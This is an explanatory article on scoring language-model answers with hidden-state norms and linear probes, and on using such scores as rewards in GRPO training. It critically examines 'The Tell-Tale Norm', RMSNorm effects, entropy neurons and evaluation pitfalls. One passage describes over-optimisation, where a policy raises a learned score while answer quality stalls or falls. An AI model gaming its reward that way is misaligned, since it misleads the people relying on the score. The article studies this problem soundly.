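# Hidden-state norms and probes as quality scores and rewards for language models

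## Hidden states, probes and rewards: the background

A hidden-state score is a number that rates a language model's answer using the vectors a model computes while processing it. A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each prediction, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer, and each of these vectors is called a hidden state. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) treats the length, or norm, of these vectors as a sign that a model is reasoning. Other researchers use the vectors to train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to separate good answers from bad ones. Either kind of score can be used to pick the best of several finished answers, or as the reward when training the model with reinforcement learning.

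### One answer through a transformer

Nearly all current language models share one architecture, the transformer. Take the question "What is 7 × 8?" and suppose that the model's vocabulary contains "56" as a single token. The model cuts the question into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in every layer two components act in turn. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither component replaces the vector; each adds something to it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the rule for layer ℓ as

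h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update,

where h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after that layer. Many papers, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) among them, call this running vector the residual stream.

Suppose a toy model has one layer and its hidden states have three entries. The last token of the question starts as (1, 0, 1), attention adds (0, 1, 1) and the feed-forward network adds (0, 1, 0), so the hidden state becomes (1, 2, 2). Because the model has only one layer, this is also its final-layer hidden state, read before the final normalisation.

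The model then normalises the vector. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a version of layer normalisation that needs less computation. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, here about 1.73, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which the toy model sets to 1. The result is (0.58, 1.15, 1.15). Doubling the original vector would give the same result, so it matters a great deal whether a norm is measured before or after this step.

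The last step applies the output matrix, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) calls the unembedding. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Let the row for "56" be (0, 1, 1), the row for "54" be (1, 0, 1) and the row for "the" be (1, 0, 0). Multiplying each row entry by entry with the normalised vector and adding up the products gives 2.31, 1.73 and 0.58. The softmax function raises e to each of these powers and divides by the total, which gives next-token probabilities of 58%, 32% and 10%. The model draws a token from this distribution, most likely "56", adds it to the text and runs again. "56" is now an input with its own hidden states, and a score for the answer is usually computed from these.

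Hidden-state vectors in real models have far more entries. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per hidden state. In a model of that size, a 200-token answer would produce about 26 million numbers. Any hidden-state score is a rule for reducing those numbers to one, and much of the disagreement between methods is about which tokens and layers to keep.

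### Norms and linear probes

The norm of a vector is its length, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For (1, 2, 2), that is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The vector (2, 4, 4) points in the same direction and has norm 6, but (2, 1, 2) also has norm 3 and points in a different direction. Computing a norm requires no training or labelled examples, but it discards the vector's direction.

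A linear probe, unlike a norm, uses the direction of a hidden state. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed fitting a separate linear classifier to the vectors at each layer of a network. They compared these probes to thermometers because a probe must not change what it measures. Their networks classified images. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, although nobody had trained the middle layers to suit a linear classifier.

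For a label with two values, such as correct and incorrect, the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one per entry of the hidden state h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its matching entry. The constant b is added to that sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose fitting gives w = (−1, 0.5, 1) and b = −1. The hidden state (1, 2, 2) then gives z = −1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 1, so p = 0.73. The hidden state (2, 1, 2) gives z = −0.5, so p = 0.38. Both vectors have norm 3, but the probe rates the first answer as probably right and the second as probably wrong.

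Fitting means adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Alain and Bengio point out that this is an easy optimisation problem, with no local optima that fall short of the best solution. They also warn of overfitting, since a probe with enough inputs can fit even random labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) face this risk in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They join hidden states from six layers into vectors of 30,720 entries for Qwen3-4B and 49,152 for Qwen3-8B, and fit their probes on 18,800 answers. These probes have more weights than training examples, so only a test on new answers can show whether they have learned anything. The researchers use a separate validation set to decide when to stop training.

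There is decent evidence that a linear classifier can predict from a model's hidden states whether its solution is correct. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They averaged each solution's hidden states over its tokens, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. It was right about 80% of the time on held-out data at every layer. The same model solves 47% of their MATH test questions on the first try, so a classifier that always predicted "incorrect" would probably be right little more than 50% of the time.

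### Reinforcement learning in one pass

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete answer sampled from it is called a rollout. The policy produces several rollouts for the same question, and something outside the policy gives each one a reward. The update then makes rollouts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

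"Better" here means better than the other rollouts in the group. This is the idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) calls methods of this family the dominant approach where a program can check the answers. GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. The update shifts the policy's weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of each rollout's tokens, scaled by the rollout's advantage A. The first answer therefore becomes more likely, the second stays about as likely as before, and the last two become less likely. To keep the steps small, GRPO clips the ratio between a rollout's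 new and old probability, which limits how far a single batch can move it, and adds a KL penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, multiplying all four rewards by a hundred does not change the advantages, so a norm in the hundreds can serve as well as a probability. The division also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as though the first answer were far better than the last. With a verifier, meaning a program or reference answer that decides correctness, four wrong answers all get zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. A continuous score almost never ties, so it will rank four wrong answers, and the policy will learn from that ranking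 whether or not it is meaningful. Some variants omit the division, a change that Lambert (2025) discusses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a cure for a related bias. In those variants, the scale of the score matters again.

### The reward model as a linear read-out

For many tasks no verifier exists, and the usual substitute is a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the construction: take a language model, remove the output matrix, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Lambert gives the version now standard, in which the new layer reads the final hidden state of the answer's last token. Written out, the reward is

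r = w·h + b,

which is the probe's formula without the final squeeze into a probability. In Nadaf's account of such models, h has already passed through the final normalisation when the weights w meet it. So the idea of scoring an answer from a hidden state is not exotic. Anyone who has trained a chatbot with a standard reward model has done it.

Training a reward model changes the hidden states, whereas training a probe leaves them fixed. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to one prompt, of which a person preferred one. It estimates the chance that the preferred answer wins as σ(r₁ − r₂), so rewards of 2 and 1 give 0.73, and training raises this chance over many thousands of pairs. Training adjusts the weights w and the whole network below them, as *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit in its definition.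 The hidden states therefore change until a linear read-out works well.

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen3 as a reward model on 95,017 preference pairs, then froze it and fitted five linear probes, for accuracy, clarity and three other qualities. Because the training had already adapted the model's hidden states to human preferences, the results provide little evidence about those of an ordinary language model. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used Qwen3-1.7B without further training. They showed it a science answer and one grading criterion, and asked whether the answer met the criterion. The model's written verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 0.443 (a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight), while a linear probe on its hidden states reached 0.835. The labels came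 from GPT-4o, so these scores measure agreement with another model's judgement. The probe was also trained on such labels and the model was not, which may explain part of the probe's lead. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless the hidden states carry information that the small model's written verdicts fail to express.

### Measuring a score: AUROC and best-of-N

Accuracy depends on the threshold between "good" and "bad", and a norm has no natural threshold. AUROC is popular because it doesn't need one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every correct answer above every wrong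 one gives 1.

A single AUROC over many questions can mislead, however. Consider a score that reacts only to how easy the question is:

| Question | Scores of correct answers | Scores of wrong answers | AUROC within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.5 |

Within each question, the score is no better than chance. When the ten answers are pooled, however, the correct answer scores higher in 20 of 25 comparisons, an AUROC of 0.80, because most correct answers belong to the easy question. The 80% accuracy that Guo and colleagues found could be partly due to the same effect. Users of the score need the within-question AUROC, since GRPO compares only answers to the same question.

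Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a score. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. How much this can help depends on the score and on the policy. If a policy is right 40% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts is correct in 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of cases. Accuracy would then range from 40% with a useless score to 87% with a perfect one, and real scores fall somewhere between.

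### Why researchers want such a score, and what it must survive

Programs can check a sum or run code against tests, but they cannot check whether a long research report covers its subject or uses its sources fairly. Xie and colleagues give such tasks as the reason to look beyond verifiers. Other graders can be expensive or slow. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted to train a model to correct its own false claims, and their most trusted grader was a large model with web search. Probes on hidden states did the grading about 90 times more cheaply per rewarded correction. These probes combine information across tokens with an attention step, so they are not strictly linear. Xie and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts took 10.7 times as long to judge as their probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

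The score takes almost no extra compute when it uses hidden states that the policy already computed while writing the answer. If the reader model, the one whose hidden states feed the score, is a frozen copy or a different model, every answer needs an extra pass through it. Training a probe also requires labels, which in both of these projects came from an expensive grader. The probe itself is small. The scorer that Guo and colleagues built for Llama-3.1-8B has about 270,000 weights, while the reward models they compared it with have 6.7 to 13 billion parameters.

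A score may predict quality on answers from a policy that was not trained to raise it, but stop doing so once the policy is trained on it, so the two cases need separate tests. A high AUROC settles only the first. Training rewards whatever increases the score, including features of the text that happened to accompany good answers, so the score can climb while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Prasad and colleagues argue that probes are safer here than full reward models, because a large network can fit limited data in many wrong ways and a small probe in few. This is a sensible argument about fitting but a weaker one about optimisation pressure, since a linear probe rewards movement of the hidden state in one fixed direction, however the policy produces it.

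Even direct tests of a probe after reinforcement learning need careful interpretation. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fits a probe on a base model to sort questions by whether their answer is derivable, then applies the frozen probe to later checkpoints. In six runs whose behaviour collapsed during training, the probe still had an AUROC between 0.895 and 0.953. But the reward in those runs came from a verifier, so the model was not rewarded for changing the probe's score.

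## Computing a hidden-state norm and what it measures

An answer has many hidden states, one for each token at each layer. Scoring the answer by hidden-state norm therefore requires choosing a layer, which tokens to include, whether to measure before or after the final normalisation, and how to combine the norms into one value. Any of these choices can change which of two answers ranks higher. Whether to measure before or after the final normalisation matters most, because normalisation removes the original vector's size.

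### Choosing the tokens and pooling over them

A language model uses the hidden state at each token to predict the next token. For the question "What is 7 × 8?", the state that produced "56" is the one at the last token of the question, and the model uses the state at "56" to predict what follows. This one-token shift hardly matters in a long answer, but in a one-word answer it changes which vector is scored. Programs that process several answers at once also pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, whose hidden states have to be left out of the score.

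Then comes pooling. Suppose a three-token answer has norms of 90, 110 and 130, and a six-token answer has a norm of 70 at every token. The first answer wins on the mean (110 against 70) and the second wins on the sum (420 against 330). *The Tell-Tale Norm* uses a sum, taken over every output token t and every layer ℓ from one third of the depth L to the top:

S = Σₜ Σ_{ℓ = L/3…L} ‖h(ℓ, t)‖.

With typical norms held equal, an answer twice as long gets twice the score.

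The order of averaging and taking the norm also matters. The vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) have a mean norm of 3, but the norm of their mean is 0. The main theorem in *The Tell-Tale Norm* is about the norm of an averaged hidden state, while the paper's score S adds up the norms of separate hidden states, so the theorem does not directly cover the score.

### Before or after the final normalisation

Written as a formula for a hidden state h with d entries, the RMSNorm step described earlier is

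RMSNorm(h) = g × h / √(mean of the squared entries + ε),

where g is the list of learned factors, called the gain, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The code file *KSA-4B-base / modeling_qwen3.py*, for a model of the Qwen3 type, follows this formula: it divides first and applies the learned weight afterwards.

For h = (2, 2, 0, 0), the mean of the squared entries is 2, so RMSNorm divides h by √2, or about 1.41. For 10h, the mean square is 200 and the divisor is about 14.1, so the factor of ten cancels. The table adds a gain of (3, 1, 1, 1) and a second vector of the same length as h.

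| Hidden state | Norm before | Gain | After normalisation | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2.83 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (20, 20, 0, 0) | 28.3 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2.83 | (3, 1, 1, 1) | (4.24, 1.41, 0, 0) | 4.47 |
| (20, 20, 0, 0) | 28.3 | (3, 1, 1, 1) | (4.24, 1.41, 0, 0) | 4.47 |
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | 2.83 | (3, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.41, 1.41) | 2 |

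With a gain of 1 everywhere, every hidden state leaves the step with the same norm, √d, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 entries. With any other gain the norm afterwards is

√d × √(Σ gᵢ²uᵢ²), where u = h / ‖h‖.

This formula depends on h only through its direction u. A norm computed after the final normalisation is therefore high when h points towards entries with a large gain, and nobody chose those gains to reflect answer quality.

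A norm read before the final normalisation measures the hidden state's size, but the output does not depend on that size. The final-layer hidden state feeds only the normalisation and the output matrix, so multiplying it by ten at every token raises the score tenfold but leaves the model's probabilities and text unchanged. The factor of ten also cancels in older models such as GPT-2, which use LayerNorm, even though LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. The size may still correlate with correctness, but only measurements can establish that, since nothing in the output step requires it.

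### Which side a library returns

Hugging Face's Transformers library has two fields that are easy to confuse, `last_hidden_state` and `hidden_states`. The second is a list with one entry for the embeddings and one for each layer. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs* warns that the last entry of this list does not always match `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the vector before returning it. In the library's code for Llama and Qwen3, `last_hidden_state` has already passed through the final normalisation, and the output matrix is applied to it directly.

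For a model with RMSNorm, two tests can show whether the returned vector comes from before or after the final normalisation. The first is to divide the vector, entry by entry, by the gain of the final normalisation. If the result has norm √d at every token, the vector comes from after normalisation. The second is to multiply the returned vector by the output matrix and check whether the result matches the model's own output scores, as it should if the vector is already normalised. To get the vector from before normalisation, a program can attach a hook, a small function that records the last block's output. The check also matters for plots of norm against layer, because if the list of hidden states ends with a normalised vector, the last point is on a different scale from the others.

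### Growth from layer to layer

Most current models use pre-norm, which means they normalise only the input to each attention or feed-forward step. They do not normalise the running vector until the end. Every block adds to that vector, so its norm "grows with depth rather than collapsing", as *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) puts it.

How fast the norm grows depends on the directions of the layers' updates. If 36 layers each added a vector as long as the starting one and at right angles to everything before it, the norm would grow by a factor of √37, about 6. If all the updates pointed in the same direction as the starting vector, the factor would be 37. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper bound on growth of the form (1 + C)^D for D blocks, where C depends on how strongly training penalises large weights. With C = 0.1 and 36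 blocks, the bound is 31 times the starting size. This does not show that real norms grow exponentially.

The measured growth of the norm varies a good deal between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) compares the norm across a range of layers in three models. In *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, Shin (2026) measured it at the last non-padding token of each of 36 prompts in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

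| Source | Model | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| *Intrinsic Structure* | GPT-2 small | grows 4.3-fold over the layers analysed |
| *Intrinsic Structure* | Gemma-2-2B | grows 1.5-fold |
| *Intrinsic Structure* | Qwen3-8B-Base | grows 4.4-fold |
| Shin | first model | median 40.8 at layer 7, 547.3 at layer 28 |
| Shin | second model | median 19.0 at layer 24 |
| Shin | third model | median 28.1 at layer 24 |

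In Shin's three models, the embedding vectors that enter the first layer all had norms below 1.11. Vectors in wider models have larger norms because they have more entries, so Shin also divides by the square root of the width. At the deepest layer measured, the results are 9.14, 0.88 and 1.16, still a tenfold gap between two models of similar size. A threshold tuned on one model is therefore useless for another.

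In Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, *The Tell-Tale Norm* finds that norms stay roughly stable over the first three quarters of the layers and rise sharply in the last quarter, so a sum over layers mostly reflects the late ones. Even if norms grew steadily by 10% per layer, the last six of the 25 layers included in S for a 36-layer model would supply 48% of the total.

Researchers disagree about whether this growth is useful. *SiameseNorm* (2026) treats it as a fault, because each block receives an input of fixed size but has to change an ever larger vector. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same point about rotation, since the same update turns a larger vector less. For example, adding (0, 3) to (4, 0) turns the vector by 37 degrees, but adding it to (40, 0) turns it by only 4. *LayerRoPE* (2026) instead interprets the growth as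 a code, expressed through the RMSNorm gains, that marks a vector's depth in the network. One experiment in *SiameseNorm* suggests that the growth is not simply a defect. Raising the initial size from about 2 to about 45 flattened the size profile over the early layers, but worsened the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4. On either interpretation, the growth indicates which layer a vector comes from and gives no information about the answer.

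Within one layer, norms differ much less. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) ran 40 prompts through each of seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and found that the norms were tightly concentrated, so hidden states differed mainly in direction. The paper gives normalisation at layer boundaries as a reason, but this is doubtful for pre-norm models, where that step does not change the running vector. Whatever the reason, such similar norms give a norm score little variation with which to distinguish answers. GRPO would then amplify whatever small differences remain.

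### A few very large coordinates

A norm can also be large because a few entries, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest. If one entry of a 4,096-entry hidden state is 500 and all the others are 1, the norm is 504, against 64 without the large entry. Used as a score, this norm in practice measures that one entry, because raising it by 10% raises the norm by about 10%, while doubling all 4,095 others raises the norm by only 2%.

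Training can produce such coordinates because they can grow very large "without much altering what the next block computes", as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. Each block receives a normalised input, so it depends far more on the direction of the hidden state than on its scale. Strictly, this argument holds only when the whole vector grows. When a single coordinate outgrows the rest, normalisation shrinks the others, in the example from 1 to 0.13, and later weights have to compensate. A sensible precaution is to compute the norm with and without the few largest coordinates. If the ranking of answers changes, the score mostly reflected those coordinates.

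### Neurons that raise the norm to lower confidence

The best-understood cause of a large final norm is related to the model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies single neurons in the last feed-forward network. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Most neurons raise or lower the logits of particular tokens, which are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. A few, called entropy neurons, have unusually large vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits.

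This happens because GPT-2 small's output matrix maps about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional hidden state space almost to zero, making them an effective null space. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions, which lengthens the hidden state but leaves the numerators of the logits unchanged. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together and the probabilities even out.

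A three-entry example shows how a hidden state's norm can rise while the model becomes less confident in its first choice. Let h = (2, 1, 0), and let the output rows for tokens A and B be (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so both rows give the third entry zero weight. After RMSNorm with a gain of 1, the logits are 3.10 and 1.55, and A has a probability of 82%. If a neuron then adds 5 to the third entry, the norm of h rises from 2.24 to 5.48, the logits fall to 1.26 and 0.63, and A's probability falls to 65%.

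To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in prediction loss. They then repeated the test with the divisor of the final normalisation frozen. Freezing it made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, the last of which uses RMSNorm. One neuron in GPT-2 small is especially active when a passage repeats and the model can predict it with confidence. Holding that neuron at its level from before the repetition cut the entropy of the output (how evenly the probability is spread) by up to 70%. Its normal activity slightly raises the loss on correct predictions and prevents large losses on confident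 wrong ones.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this further by replacing the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a linear step. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest of these neurons then had no effect, as the mechanism predicts. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened them somewhat, so the change may not be due entirely to removing the normalisation. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same neurons before and after chat training, and concludes that they cannot explain why the two versions of a model differ in confidence. The neurons also affect more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), switching them off changed whether a model answered from its memory or from the text it was given, and did so more often than switching off random sets of neurons.

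Through this mechanism, a larger norm means a less certain prediction. *The Tell-Tale Norm* reports correlations in the same direction, with a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.67 between late-layer norms and output entropy across four models. These correlations don't prove that entropy neurons are responsible, but they make it hard to interpret a large norm as a sign of confidence.

### The argument from image classifiers

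In computer vision, the usual claim is the opposite. Networks often give longer feature vectors (the hidden state just before the output layer) to images like those they trained on than to unfamiliar ones, and researchers use this difference to detect unfamiliar inputs. The simple explanation is that a longer vector always lowers the training loss once the right class has the highest logit. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability given to the right class, and an ordinary image classifier computes the logits by multiplying the feature vector directly by its output weights. Suppose the right class has a logit of 2 and the only other class has a logit of 1, which gives the right class a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Tripling the vector triples both logits, and the loss falls to 0.05. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution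 Detection* (2022) describes cross-entropy as forcing this vector to be large, and presents a method for choosing a better layer to measure.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the simple explanation doesn't hold in general. When they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, norms fell overall but still separated familiar from unfamiliar images just as clearly. Their own explanation uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The layers above a hidden vector a act like a table of weights, with one row per class. The table still works as a rough classifier if each weight is replaced by its sign, +1 or −1. If training has matched the right class's row to the pattern of active and inactive neurons, that class's score equals the L1 norm. For a = (3, 0, 2) and the row (+1, −1, +1),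 both are 5. The norm is then the top logit of a classifier hidden in the layer, and behaves like any other confidence score.

The evidence for the plain norm is mixed even in vision. Park and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.4% for separating familiar from unfamiliar images with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but only 58.0% with one trained on the much larger ImageNet. Dividing by the number of active neurons raised the ImageNet figure to 92.3%. The ImageNet network was trained with a contrastive loss, so its poor result is not direct evidence against the cross-entropy argument. Müller and Hein (2025) show in *Mahalanobis++* that the pattern does not hold in general. In one strong ImageNet model, norms varied widely between and within classes, which harmed a detector based on distances between features. Discarding the norm improved that detector consistently across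 44 models. Language models may have a similar problem, because their norms may differ between questions for reasons unrelated to which answer is right.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* carries the argument over to language models as support for its claim that high norms mark reasoning. It writes the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state as a sum of output-matrix rows, each weighted by its prediction error. That formula is correct when the output matrix multiplies h directly, as in the image classifiers, but it leaves out the final normalisation. With RMSNorm in between, and ignoring ε, the gradient is

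(1/r) × (v − (v·h / ‖h‖²) h),

where r is the root mean square of h and v is the original sum with each entry multiplied by its gain. The subtraction removes whatever part of v lies along h. For h = (2, 2, 0, 0) and v = (−1, 0, 0, 0), the result is (−0.35, 0.35, 0, 0), which is at right angles to h. For 10h it has the same direction and a tenth of the size. The loss can turn the hidden state, but it gains nothing from lengthening it, so the step from cross-entropy to large norms fails for the final-layer hidden state. At earlier layers the scale matters somewhat more, because it sets how much later updates count.

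Training can still change the norm indirectly. A small step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer, and the weights that produce the hidden state may grow for other reasons. *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, 2023) found that when image classifiers were trained with normalised features, the norm before normalisation tracked uncertainty well, and better than in networks trained without normalisation. Familiar images again had the longer vectors. A norm that doesn't affect the output can therefore carry information, but entropy neurons push it in the opposite direction, so the sign of its relationship with uncertainty has to be measured separately for each language model.

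## Ranking answers by norm or layer-to-layer movement, without training

*The Tell-Tale Norm*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses the hidden-state norm to pick one of several answers to a question. Other researchers score answers by how far the hidden state moves from one layer or token to the next. None of these scores requires a trained classifier, but researchers still need labelled answers to find out whether a high score indicates a good or bad answer, and this differs between models.

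### From the norm to reasoning features

The argument in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that large norms mark reasoning starts from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of fixed vectors, called features, only a few of which are active at any one token:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here dᵢ is the vector of feature i, and zᵢ, which is never negative, is its activation. The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on hidden states from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They collected two responses to each question, one with written-out reasoning and one without. The "reasoning features" are those whose average activation was higher by the largest amount in the responses with reasoning than in those without. This definition doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was successful.

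If the features have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖h‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₘ². The paper proves an approximate version, with error terms for imperfect reconstruction and for small overlaps between features. It then compares the average hidden state of the response with reasoning to that of the response without. Let D be the difference between the squared norms of these two averages. Leaving out the error terms, the main theorem is

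√D ≤ total rise in reasoning-feature activation ≤ √k × √D,

where k is the number of active reasoning features.

The weak point is that the sum of squares covers every feature, not just those for reasoning. If one answer activates a reasoning feature at 3 and a legal vocabulary feature at 4, its norm is 5. An answer that activates only the legal vocabulary feature, at 5, has the same norm. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that both responses share the same "base" content and differ only in an added reasoning component. This is a fair approximation when comparing answers to one question with and without reasoning. But when choosing among candidate answers, all of them contain reasoning, and the theorem does not distinguish good reasoning from bad.

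The bounds are also loose. One feature with activation 2 and four features with activation 1 each both give a norm of 2, but the activations add up to 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. The theorem is about averages over whole responses, which mix the features of many tokens and so can have many more active features than the few at a single token. The paper counts 668 reasoning features in its own checks, and with that many, the sum of activations can vary by a factor of up to √668, or about 26, at the same norm.

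Those checks support part of the account. Averaged over the last quarter of layers, the base component had a norm of about 186 and the reasoning component about 117, with a cosine of only 0.057 between them. On these figures, reasoning would lengthen the average hidden state by about 21%. The average overlap between feature vectors was only 0.017, but if 100 equally active features all overlapped by that much, the overlap terms would total 1.7 times the sum of squares. Real overlaps can have either sign and partly cancel, so these terms leave a gap in the proof but are not evidence against the relation.

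### Correlations across layers and with entropy

Across all layers, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with reasoning-feature activation in four models. This is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities rise towards the end of the network. Any two quantities that rise steadily with depth have a rank correlation of 1 across layers, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The paper does not include the obvious baseline, which is the layer number itself. It does include the entropy of predictions read out at each layer, which correlated with the same features at −0.62 to −0.72. This also points to a shared trend, because the correlation would appear if predictions simply became more certain with depth. A better test would compare answers at a fixed layer to see whether those with larger norms have more active reasoning features.

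The norm's correlation with output entropy raises a different problem. *The Tell-Tale Norm* interprets high-entropy tokens as decision points, where several continuations compete. In layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with high norms do include many connectives such as "if", "then" and "but". But wrong answers also contain decision points, perhaps more of them. Furuya and Tanimura (2026) found that higher average entropy went with wrong answers in all three of their Qwen3 models, on all five test sets (*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*). If the norm rises with entropy, that link alone would make ranking by norm favour wrong answers.

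### Suppressing the high-norm tokens

To test whether large norms matter for reasoning, the researchers shrank them while the model ran. In the last quarter of layers, they multiplied a token's hidden state by 0.1 whenever its norm exceeded a threshold that adapted to the layer. As a control, they scaled the hidden states of the same proportion of randomly chosen tokens by the same factor.

Suppressing high-norm tokens often reduced accuracy much more than suppressing random ones. In Qwen3-14B, suppressing 1% of tokens per layer lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 58.8% to 11.4% for high-norm tokens and to 46.8% for random ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, accuracy on the same test fell from 50.5% to 47.6% for high-norm tokens and to 48.6% for random ones. The control results for Qwen3-32B are unusable as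 printed because the columns seem to have shifted. The score for one benchmark after random suppression equals the untouched model's score on another.

The control scales the same number of tokens by the same factor, but it doesn't match the size of the change. Multiplying a vector of norm 300 by 0.1 reduces its norm by 270, while a vector of norm 100 loses only 90. The outliers may also include tokens with the massive activations described earlier, which may be necessary for the model to process any text.

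A worked example in the paper suggests that the damage goes beyond reasoning. Suppressing 91 high-norm tokens out of 2,048 reduced Qwen's solution to a simple money problem to fragments and repeated symbols. Suppressing 271 random tokens badly garbled the text, but the solution still reached the right total of $120. A model that can no longer write sentences will fail a reasoning test for that reason alone. Even a perfect control would show only that the model depends on its high-norm states, and it could depend on them equally for right and wrong answers.

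### Choosing one of several answers

The selection experiment bears most directly on quality. The researchers ran each model eight times on each benchmark, chose the answer with the highest norm score, and compared its accuracy with the average over the eight runs. That average is what picking an answer at random would achieve. They also tested two versions of DeepConf, a method that uses the model's confidence in its own tokens to filter or weight answers before a vote. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-4B, in percent:

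| Benchmark | Average of eight | Norm selection | DeepConf, filtered | DeepConf, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 95.8 |
| BBH | 84.8 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| GPQA | 48.9 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | 71.4 | 65.2 | 61.1 |

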